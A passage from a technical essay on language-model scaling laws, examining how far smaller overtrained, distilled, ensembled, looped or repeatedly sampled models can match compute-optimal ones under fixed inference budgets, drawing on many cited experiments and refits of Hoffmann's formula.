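Halving the size takes little extra training compute, and a developer who expects heavy use, or plans to draw many samples per query, has good reason to do it. The limit of one seventh can be approached but not reached, and the compute needed near it depends heavily on the exact constants. The same calculation on the blog Educating Silicon gave almost 600,000 times the compute for the 15% model, which matches the formula's result when the exponents are rounded to two decimals.

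All of this extrapolates far beyond the data. The refit draws on models with up to 16.2 billion parameters and runs of up to 318 billion tokens, and training Chinchilla took about 45 times as much compute as the run that used the most. No experiment has come near unlimited data, although experiments with overtrained models cover part of the range beyond compute-optimal training.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such extrapolations can vary. They took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, fitted the usual formula by the usual method, and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Poor optimisation caused some of this variation, but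 better optimisation doesn't always remove it. On synthetic data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

The recommended balance between model size and data is much more reliable. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work has reproduced it and found it robust to sizable perturbations. This supports the estimated share of one half more than it supports any particular value in nats because, if the two terms add, the share depends only on how the optimum changes with compute.

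### The gap shrinks, but towards what?

On the frontier, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which with the refit is C^(−0.18). Ten times the compute removes about a third of it. At a thousand times Chinchilla's budget, only 0.046 nats would remain, and the data gap would be about half of that, 0.022 nats. These figures could be taken to mean that the data gap hardly matters and that frontier models are converging on the best possible predictor.

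The gap shrinks, but the models are converging on E, the limit for one training recipe and one architecture. Another architecture can do better with the same training budget, as the xLSTM models did.

The inference budget also grows with training compute. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the optimal model would have about 34 times as many parameters, and so could use 34 times as much compute per prediction. It should then be compared with the best program that fits this larger budget. As at Chinchilla's scale, a network one seventh as large could approach the same loss. So the absolute gap in nats can become very small while the model still uses about seven times as much inference compute as its loss requires. The factor of seven is a lower bound, because the comparison covers only smaller transformers trained in the same way.

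### What E measures

The objection would be stronger if E were the entropy of text, because a model approaching E would then be approaching the best prediction any program could make. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E this way, writing that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This is true only if the weights, program and computation gaps all vanish as transformers grow. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which fits a common E to two kinds of model that process images and text, explicitly states the assumption that both kinds can eliminate any error that depends on architecture.

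Some errors will not go away with scale. A model with a context of 2,048 tokens cannot use a name that appeared 3,000 tokens ago, however many parameters it has. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) suggests that the average entropy a model faces should fall as it becomes able to use more context. If so, E depends partly on the context length the researchers chose.

The estimates of E also differ, even for the Chinchilla experiments alone. The original fit gives 1.69 nats and the refit gives 1.82. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same additive formula to the reconstructed data with slightly different settings and got 1.91. These estimates span 0.22 nats, which is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the refit.

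A different formula can change the estimate even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* gets a substantial floor for computer code from Hoffmann's formula, but one close to zero from Farseer, a more flexible formula. Both numbers are guesses about where the curve will flatten, based on runs that have not reached the flat part, so neither is a measurement of entropy.

Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their formulas but tentatively estimated the entropy. Two of their power laws cross at a certain scale and contradict each other beyond it, and they conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there was about 1.7 nats per token, close to Hoffmann's 1.69, but the two studies used different text and divided it into tokens differently, so the match is weak evidence. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly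 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as "many orders of magnitude away". Chinchilla, trained two years later, used about two thirds of that compute.

A measured loss gives an upper limit on the entropy of the test text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte as its working value, but repeats its fits with 0.638, the lowest loss that any model in its comparison achieved (Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base). The extrapolation favours 0.593, but no measurement rules out a much lower entropy.

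An error in the loss floor E can change the smallest matching size without changing the data share. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, a series of open language models trained on the same text, with and without a floor. Leaving it out changed the scaling exponent by nearly a factor of two. If a wrong floor halved both α and β from 0.35 to 0.175, the data share would stay the same, because it depends only on their ratio. The estimated smallest matching size would fall from about a seventh of the frontier model's size to about a fiftieth.

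### When size and data interact

Hoffmann's formula assumes that the benefit of more data doesn't depend on model size. Videau and colleagues tested this assumption on two large sets of training runs: Farseer, which has 404 combinations of model size and data, and their own SK-Grid, which has 134. They estimated how much the benefit of extra parameters changes as data increases. In an additive formula like Hoffmann's, this change is zero. They found an interaction across the whole Farseer set, and in most of it, increasing size and data together helped more than the separate effects would predict.

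Their Skaling law adds one constant, k:

> L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On the two sets of runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. For three SK-Grid runs well beyond the fitted range, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, but in a similar test on Farseer it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Hoffmann's formula was least accurate where model size and data were most out of balance. This is a problem for estimating the data gap, which compares a balanced model with an extremely unbalanced one.

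The condition for the optimum does not change. Raising the sum to a positive power and adding a constant doesn't move the point where the sum is smallest, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β still holds. (The best ratio of tokens to parameters can still be very different, because the fitted constants are different. On Farseer at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the additive formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and the Skaling law 20 to 40.)

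The formula for the smallest matching model survives unchanged. Two models have the same loss whenever their sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever k is, so n/N is still (β/(α + β))^(1/α). The data share is still constant at every scale, but its value is now

> 1 − (β/(α + β))^k

For k below 1, this is smaller than before. With k = 0.31, halving the sum inside the brackets removes only 19% of the reducible loss. Using the published constants for the full sets of runs, the two results come out as follows:

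| Runs and formula | Data share | Smallest matching size |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, additive | 0.53 | 1/16 |
| Farseer, Skaling | 0.22 | 1/6.5 |
| SK-Grid, additive | 0.52 | 1/9 |
| SK-Grid, Skaling | 0.21 | 1/2.9 |

The fraction therefore changes from about half to about a fifth. Even the size ratio changes by a factor of 2.5 to 3, although its formula stays the same.

The two formulas' estimated gaps in nats are closer than these shares suggest, because the Skaling law also lowers E, so more of the loss counts as reducible. On SK-Grid, E falls from 1.75 to 1.14. For a frontier model with a loss of 2.35, roughly what both formulas predict at 10²¹ FLOP, the data gap is 0.31 with the additive formula and 0.26 with the Skaling law. On Farseer, E falls from 0.45 to 0.03. In Videau and colleagues' fits, a lower k can compensate for a lower E, and none of their runs is large enough to separate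 the two, so they do not take the low E to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

The correction is smaller for Chinchilla. On the reconstructed Chinchilla measurements, k is about 0.77, and the Skaling law predicts about as well as the additive one. With this k, the data share is about 41% if α and β are roughly equal, as in Epoch AI's refit. Videau and colleagues think differences in training settings may explain part of the variation in k. They tuned learning rates and batch sizes for each combination of model size and data, which was not done for the Chinchilla runs.

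*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a more extreme law, in which the reducible loss is the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. The best use of a training budget then makes the terms equal, so more data alone would not lower the loss, because the size term would stay the same. The data share would be zero, and no smaller model could match a frontier one. This is hard to reconcile with Sardana and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model, whose loss was still falling at 500 times Hoffmann's recommended ratio.

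## Experiments that improve a model without raising its inference cost

Scaling laws estimate the data gap by extrapolating far beyond any real training run. Researchers can also measure part of a model's distance from the best predictor directly, by searching for better weights while keeping the network's size and architecture fixed so that the inference cost stays the same. Any improvement is a lower bound on how far the original model was from the best predictor for that inference budget.

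### Training for longer

The simplest way to get better weights is to train on more text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, or about 14 tokens per parameter. It reached a perplexity of 21.2 on held-out text, which is a loss of 3.05 nats (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). A model of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens reached 12.5, or 2.53 nats. So the first model, trained on close to the training-compute-optimal amount of text, was at least 0.53 nats worse than the best predictor at its inference cost. Lu and Liu used the same peak learning rate for every run, so poor tuning of the shorter run may account for some of the difference.

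*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a model that started with more training data. The perplexity of a transformer with 238 million parameters fell from 14.65 after 12.5 billion tokens to 12.15 after 100 billion, a gain of 0.19 nats. A looped variant with 136 million parameters was ahead of the transformer at 12.5 billion tokens, with 14.40, but slightly behind at 100 billion, with 12.19. Its early lead probably came from learning faster, not from being a better program. When other architectures win at a fixed training budget, part of their lead may also come from a smaller data gap.

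Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text within a training run. They trained only the smallest size on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. At every size, the loss kept falling as training data increased, and benchmark scores improved with it, though each further reduction in loss took many more tokens than the last.

They took this to mean that there was no evidence for de Vries's critical model size, below which no amount of training text would let a network match a frontier model. But Hoffmann's formula also predicts that loss keeps falling towards a limit, so a curve that is still falling does not rule out a critical size.

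The longer runs showed that fits to runs of ordinary length overestimate the benefit of extra training text. When Sardana and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got α = 0.08 and β = 0.13. With all the runs, they got 0.18 and 0.24. With the first pair of values, the formula for the smallest model that can match a frontier model gives a network about 1/400 the frontier model's size. With the second pair, it gives about 1/20. Even the full fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model poorly.

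Developers overtrain because it saves money once people use the model. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer can match the quality of a training-compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. If the model then processes 10 trillion tokens, this cuts total compute by 28%. The savings in money can be larger, because chips work far below their peak speed when they generate tokens one at a time. For a 70-billion-parameter model that processes two trillion tokens, the training-compute-optimal choice takes 1.3% more FLOP than the best one but costs 36% more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to overtrain, which applies when a model answers each question several times.

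Overtraining is now normal. Among the 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning) covered by *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, and the median one below 1 billion on about 6,800. If all the text were fresh, going from 20 to 1,040 tokens per parameter would remove about 76% of the data term with Epoch AI's value of β, and about 61% with the value from all of Sardana and colleagues' runs. The constant data share on the training frontier is therefore a poor guide to the data gap of a typical small model in use.

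Longer training can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its training, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks.

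In smaller controlled runs, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so Springer and colleagues think the same sensitivity explains the decline. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model, but at 3 trillion tokens that model had trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model had reached roughly 2,300 before it declined. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) looked for a similar reversal after enlarging a trained network and training it further, but found no firm evidence of one. Problem B concerns the base model's loss, which shows no sign of harm from overtraining.

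### Learning from a larger model

Distillation uses a second model, the teacher, to find better weights for a small one, the student:

1. The teacher reads a passage and, at each position, gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary.
2. The student reads the same passage and gives its own probabilities.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under the teacher's probabilities, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree completely.
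4. Users run only the student, so its inference cost does not change.

Ordinary training shows the student one token at each position. If a sentence begins "She put the book on the" and continues with "table", the student learns only that "table" came next. A teacher might also give high probabilities to "shelf" and "floor", but storing this extra information takes space. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports storing about two kilobytes of an 8-billion-parameter teacher's output for every token in a collection of about 1.7 trillion.

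The largest controlled study of distillation is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In some experiments they fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and data, and in others they fixed the student and varied the teacher. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The resulting law has the form

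> L_S = L_T + g · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

where L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss. The law fitted their results to within about 1%.

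Distillation beats ordinary training on the same number of tokens when a suitable teacher already exists and the student's token budget is modest. With enough tokens, ordinary training catches up and then does better, unless the teacher is exactly right for the student. Larger students need more compute before ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always produces a better student for the same total compute.

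That last result matters to a developer but not to Problem B, which ignores how hard the weights are to find. For Problem B, it matters more that ordinary training catches up. Suppose a teacher gave the true probability of every token. Over an endless supply of text, the observed tokens would average out to the same probabilities, so this teacher would make training less noisy without changing which weights are best. Real teachers make errors, which their students learn to copy. Distillation of this kind therefore seems to narrow the data gap but do little about the weights gap.

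In Lu and Liu's experiments, training on more text lowered the loss more than distillation did and took less compute. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, mixing the teacher's probabilities with the real next tokens. The best teacher, with 8 billion parameters, lowered perplexity by 4.3%, which is a 0.044-nat drop in loss. Training a model of the student's size on 300 billion tokens without a teacher lowered the loss by 0.18 nats. By the 6ND and 2N rules, the longer run took about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, while training and running the teacher and then training the student took about 5.2 × 10²¹. Distillation looked better on other kinds of text, such as computer code and legal judgments, where the best teacher lowered perplexity by 8.9% on average.

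### Abundant compute and little text

A developer who has run out of new text can still spend more compute on the text they already have. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this with only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text lowers the model's loss on new text at first, but after too many passes the model memorises details that do not recur elsewhere, and the loss rises.

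The first remedy was heavier weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. A 300-million-parameter model trained with heavier weight decay reached a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.75 for the best result at any model size with the usual setting.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a set of models trained from different random starting points whose predictions are combined. They averaged the log-probabilities and rescaled the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. If G(x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the members give to token x, and Z is the sum of G(x) over the vocabulary, then at each position

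> ensemble loss = average loss of the members + ln Z

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and ln Z is never positive. An ensemble is therefore at least as good as its average member, and it gains more when the members disagree.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times the inference compute of one model, so its gain does not count under a fixed inference budget. To remove the extra compute, Kim and colleagues had the ensemble generate new text, then trained a 300-million-parameter student from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

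| Trained from 200 million tokens of web text | Loss | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| One 300-million-parameter model, heavy weight decay | 3.57 | 1 |
| Same-size student of one 300-million-parameter model | about 3.43 | 1 |
| Same-size student of the eight-model ensemble | 3.36 | 1 |
| The eight-model ensemble | 3.32 | 8 |
| One model of unlimited size, heavy weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 | unlimited |

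The ensemble's student has a loss 0.21 nats lower than that of the ordinary model of the same size. Its loss is also below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained with heavy weight decay. The limit of that recipe's scaling curve is therefore not the best loss obtainable from this text, even for a small network.

These gains are large partly because the models were trained on so little text. They had 200 million tokens for 300 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the Chinchilla ratio. A model on the training frontier is much less short of data, so the same methods would probably help it less.

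Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42, mainly with heavier weight decay. They then added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with a random selection of the earlier tokens hidden. This lowered the loss by only about 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model, but by 0.03 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, from 3.347 to 3.317. The extra task requires more training compute but leaves inference unchanged.

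Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, improved the ensembles themselves by collecting many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during a few long training runs, with each version learning partly from the one before. On 100 million tokens, their best ensemble reached a loss of 2.987, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. The comparison is not at equal inference compute, because their best ensembles had many more than eight members and each member adds a full forward pass. They suggested distilling the ensemble into one model but did not try it.

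A student can also learn from text that another model has rewritten. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used the same 300-million-parameter model and 200 million tokens, but with a baseline loss of 3.55. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrase every document 32 times, and training on the original and rephrased text together lowered the loss on the original kind of text to 3.41. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document lowered it to about 3.34. The Llama model had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge outside the dataset. That would weaken a claim about data efficiency, but Problem B does not restrict where the weights come from. A 300-million-parameter network can reach about 3.34 on this text, so the baseline loss was at least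 about 0.21 nats above that of the best predictor with the same inference cost.

### When a student stops improving

A student's loss can level off because the network has reached its limit or because the training method has. Distillation provides clear examples of the second case. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Lu and Liu saw a mild version of this. Their 8-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's perplexity by 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 80 billion tokens, but by only 4.0% when it had trained on 300 billion. Since the student did better with the weaker teacher, its network had not reached its limit with the stronger one.

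Using the same teacher differently can also lower the loss that a model of a given size reaches. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) first distilled a 135-million-parameter student in the standard way, which lowered its loss by 0.017 nats compared with ordinary training. In a second run, they merged neighbouring tokens into single inputs for the first 30% of training. Real text contains no such inputs, but the teacher can still make predictions for them, and the student learned to match those predictions. The final loss on normal text fell by a further 0.025 nats with the same number of training steps. Without a teacher, training on merged tokens left the model 0.03 nats worse than ordinary training.

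This result is more relevant to frontier models than the experiments with very little text, because the student had about 31 tokens per parameter, not far from the Chinchilla ratio. Together, the two gains show that the ordinary model's loss is at least 0.042 nats above that of the best predictor with the same inference budget. Standard distillation alone would have revealed less than half of those 0.042 nats.

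The gains from separate experiments can't simply be added together, because different methods can fix the same problem. In a test with repeated text, Cai and colleagues gained 0.033 nats by tuning weight decay and 0.032 by adding noise to the inputs, but only about 0.055 by doing both. Similarly, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that distilling a model into a copy of itself does not add to the benefit of ensembling, although rewritten text does.

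These experiments also do not show how large the gains would be at the frontier. Cai and colleagues' biggest student, with half a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, not counting the teacher. Chinchilla took about 20,000 times as much. The trends with model size do not settle the question either, since the gain from merged tokens was slightly smaller in the larger student, at 0.020 nats, while the gain from hidden tokens grew with the model. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that their improvements in data efficiency would persist with more text, but the largest dataset behind those fits has 1.6 billion tokens, about a 900th of what Chinchilla was trained on.

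## Experiments that spend inference compute on samples and reasoning

The losses in the previous sections all come from one forward pass per token, which takes about 2N FLOP. Problem B allows other ways to use the same compute. With Chinchilla's 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a developer could run a 70-billion-parameter network once or a 7-billion-parameter network ten times.

The extra passes could go into reasoning. In *RLP* (2025), a model writes a short chain of thought before it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Its training reward is

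> log p(token | context, thought) − log p(token | context)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the same network, which predicts without the thought. A positive reward means that thinking lowered the loss on that token. Developers measure ordinary pretraining loss without such thinking, so it includes neither the gain nor the extra compute. With a 99-token thought, a prediction takes about 100 passes, so the fair comparison is with a single-pass model about 100 times as large.

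Most people who use a language model want a correct answer, so a compute budget for the whole query often makes more sense than a budget per token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that an answer of T tokens from a model with N parameters takes 2NT FLOP plus the compute for attention, which grows with the square of the length. When attention is a small part of the total, a model half the size can write twice as many tokens with the same compute, either as one longer chain of reasoning or as several attempts. The paper cites studies in which small models with more tokens beat larger ones with fewer at the same inference budget. Those studies used training-compute-optimal models, so someone who cares only about inference should do even better with a small overtrained model.

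### Choosing a model for many attempts

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues choose the model's size, its training data and the number of attempts together. Training and inference have separate budgets:

> minimise L(N, D, k) over N, D and k, subject to 6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

Here k is the number of independent answers the model samples for each question. They count the inference budget per token of the answer and leave out attention. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of the k samples is correct is

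> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

They model success in two ways. The first takes the average of −ln(pass@k) over all questions as the loss, and adds a term for attempts to Hoffmann's formula:

> L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

If the developer spends both budgets in full, D = C_train/6N and k = C_inf/2N, so a smaller network gets more data and more attempts. The loss is then lowest where

> αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

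The condition for Problem A is the same but without the last term. That term makes the right-hand side larger, so the size term must also be larger, which means a smaller network.

The second way predicts accuracy directly. Roberts and colleagues describe how p varies between questions with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean and spread depend on the loss that Hoffmann's formula predicts. Averaging pass@k over this distribution gives the expected accuracy. Putting the model's average accuracy into the formula for pass@k instead can give too high a result. For example, if a model always solves one of two questions and never solves the other, its average accuracy is 50%, which would give a pass@2 of 75%, but its actual pass@2 is 50%.

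Here is what happens when N is halved, with a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 million | 250 million |
| Training tokens | 8.5 billion | 17 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 17 | 68 |
| Attempts per question | 2 | 4 |

If the larger model gets a question right 20% of the time, two attempts give it a 36% chance of success. The smaller model can match that with four attempts if it gets the question right 10.6% of the time. In general, with twice as many attempts, the smaller model breaks even at a success rate of 1 − √(1 − p) per attempt, where p is the larger model's rate. This is about half of p on very hard questions, but when p is 90%, the smaller model needs 68%. Extra attempts therefore compensate for a smaller network mainly on questions where single attempts usually fail.

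Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Porian and colleagues had already trained 85 of these, and Roberts and colleagues added 21 overtrained ones. They used eight tasks simple enough for small models. Four were existing benchmarks: LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and the science tests ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. The other four were sets of 1,000 short questions, generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on factual recall, arithmetic, everyday causes and spatial relations. They calculated p from the probability each model gave to the correct answer instead of drawing samples.

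They then set the inference budget to 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, the compute used by one pass through Chinchilla, and extended the fits to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest in the experiments. In both versions, the optimum was a far smaller network trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In a more modest test, they fitted the formulas to the 85 older models and used them to predict the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The average relative error was 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the accuracy version, and both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

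The measured results point the same way. With the two budgets from the worked case, the best overtrained model beat the Chinchilla-optimal one on every task:

| Task | Best overtrained model (parameters) | Chinchilla-optimal model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Factual recall | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
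| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial relations | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

Scores on the science tests are far below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option test, because the model must produce the text of the right answer instead of choosing an option. The inference budget allows 27 attempts by the 37-million-parameter model but one by the 901-million-parameter model, so several rows compare 27 attempts with one. If the inference budget stays fixed, a developer who follows Hoffmann's rule can get worse results from a larger training budget, because the recommended model is larger and can make fewer attempts.

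Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the three science tests in two ways, and the overtrained model still scored higher in all six comparisons. The closest was on SciQ, where the overtrained 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% and the 347-million-parameter model scored 57.6%. The best amount of overtraining fell somewhat after fine-tuning, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

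### Recognising a correct answer

Pass@k reflects useful performance only if someone can recognise a correct answer. The researchers in these experiments knew the answers in advance, but a user with 27 guesses at the last word of a passage has to pick one without knowing which is right.

Drawing more samples also doesn't improve the model as a predictor, because its next-token probabilities, and therefore its loss, stay the same. The 455-million-parameter model in the LAMBADA comparison should have a next-token loss about 0.37 nats lower than the 37-million-parameter model, according to Epoch AI's refit of Hoffmann's formula. The larger model is therefore the better solution to Problem B, although the smaller one has a much higher pass@k.

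Sampling many answers works best for programs and formal proofs, because a computer can check them. But the checker may be wrong. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and its checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The first answer to pass is correct with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. More attempts raise the chance that an answer passes, but the first to pass is still correct only 71% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time does better with one attempt and no checker.

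*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies repeated sampling on two sets of programming exercises whose tests miss some errors. Weaker models were more likely to write wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of samples could raise them to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

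### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much of one kind of compute could replace the other without changing performance. They give their results in powers of ten, which come to about these factors:

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning (removing small weights and retraining) | 10 times more | 10 times less |
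| Tree search in the board game Hex | 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

The last two rows, both from the program-writing system AlphaCode, show how much the benefit of extra samples depends on the checker. When checking is difficult, AlphaCode may submit only ten of its samples, and extra samples stop helping once its filter can no longer pick out the good ones. The figures for easy checking come from a curve extended over twice the range of the data, and Epoch AI has little confidence in them. On a set of mathematics problems, more samples eventually stopped helping. There is no estimate for chains of thought because there was too little data in 2023, though they have since become a standard use of inference compute.

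The overtraining figure is based on Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with its original constants. Epoch AI also gives a more generous figure, in which using 100 times the training compute reduces inference compute tenfold. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the first tradeoff is possible but the second is not, because the smallest model that can match the frontier model is about a seventh of its size. Even with the original constants, a tenfold saving is right at the limit of what the formula allows.

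The benefit of extra sampling also changes as a model improves. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) derives this for a simple linear model with questions of varying difficulty and a perfect checker. The share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b). More training data raises b, up to a limit set by how many questions are extremely hard. With b = 0.5, ten times as many attempts remove 68% of the failures, and with b = 1 they remove 90%. Levi recommends spending compute on training until b is close to its limit, then on more attempts.

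A company has to pay for both training and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute, the company can spend 10 units on each and get the same performance for a total of 20 instead of 101. At that rate, an equal split minimizes the total. If a tenfold cut in training compute requires 100 times the inference compute, training should get two thirds of the total. As with Sardana and colleagues' objective, minimizing the total does not solve Problem B.

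### Running the same layers again

A looped model uses more compute per prediction without adding parameters. If m of a network's ℓ layers run twice, each token takes (ℓ + m)/ℓ times as much compute.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, added loops of this kind to Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters while fine-tuning them to reason. The loops raised the cost per token by 25%. Each looped model had a twin with identical training and no loop, which could use the compute it saved to write longer answers. They also tried a simple rule called budget forcing, which ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit so that the model always has room to answer. These are the average scores on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, where the unlooped model never used more inference FLOP than the looped one:

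| Model | Best unlooped result | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| 0.8 billion, budget forcing | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| 4 billion | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| 4 billion, budget forcing | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| 9 billion | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| 9 billion, budget forcing | 90.2% | 90.2% |

Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gained from the loop, and none of the differences at 4 and 9 billion parameters is statistically significant. Easy tests don't explain the lack of gains at the larger sizes, because the 4-billion-parameter model still had room to improve. On a wider set of benchmarks that included competition mathematics and graduate-level science, it scored 7.9 points less than the 9-billion-parameter model, and the loop did not change its average. Sukthanker and Cameron do not know why only the smallest model benefits.

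Budget forcing alone raised the unlooped model from 44% to 54%, while the loop alone raised it to 48%. The original model therefore scored at least ten points below what its weights could achieve with the same inference compute per query, because it often ran out of tokens before answering.

Models trained with loops from the start give mixed results. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* compares dense models that use about the same FLOP per token. In its largest runs, a model that ran its shared layers four times had a loss 0.061 nats higher than an ordinary model, but it had about 41% as many parameters. *SMELT* (2026) avoids this parameter gap by using sparse models, which keep most of their parameters in blocks called experts. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice, with narrower layers and more experts to keep FLOP per token, total parameters and cache size close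 to those of the ordinary model. The looped models had a lower loss at every size, and needed 6.8–18.0% less training compute to reach the same loss.

Because inference FLOP and memory were both nearly fixed, this is direct evidence that the ordinary sparse models were not the best predictors for their budgets. But adding loops doesn't help indefinitely. In *SMELT*, two passes worked better than three or four, and in *Parcae* (2026) the benefit of extra loops at inference levelled off.

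### What the budget counts

The case for drawing many samples from a small model is weaker once the budget includes memory traffic. A model has to read its cache for each new token, and small models have large caches for their size. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 gigabytes of weights and needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs 8 gigabytes of cache.

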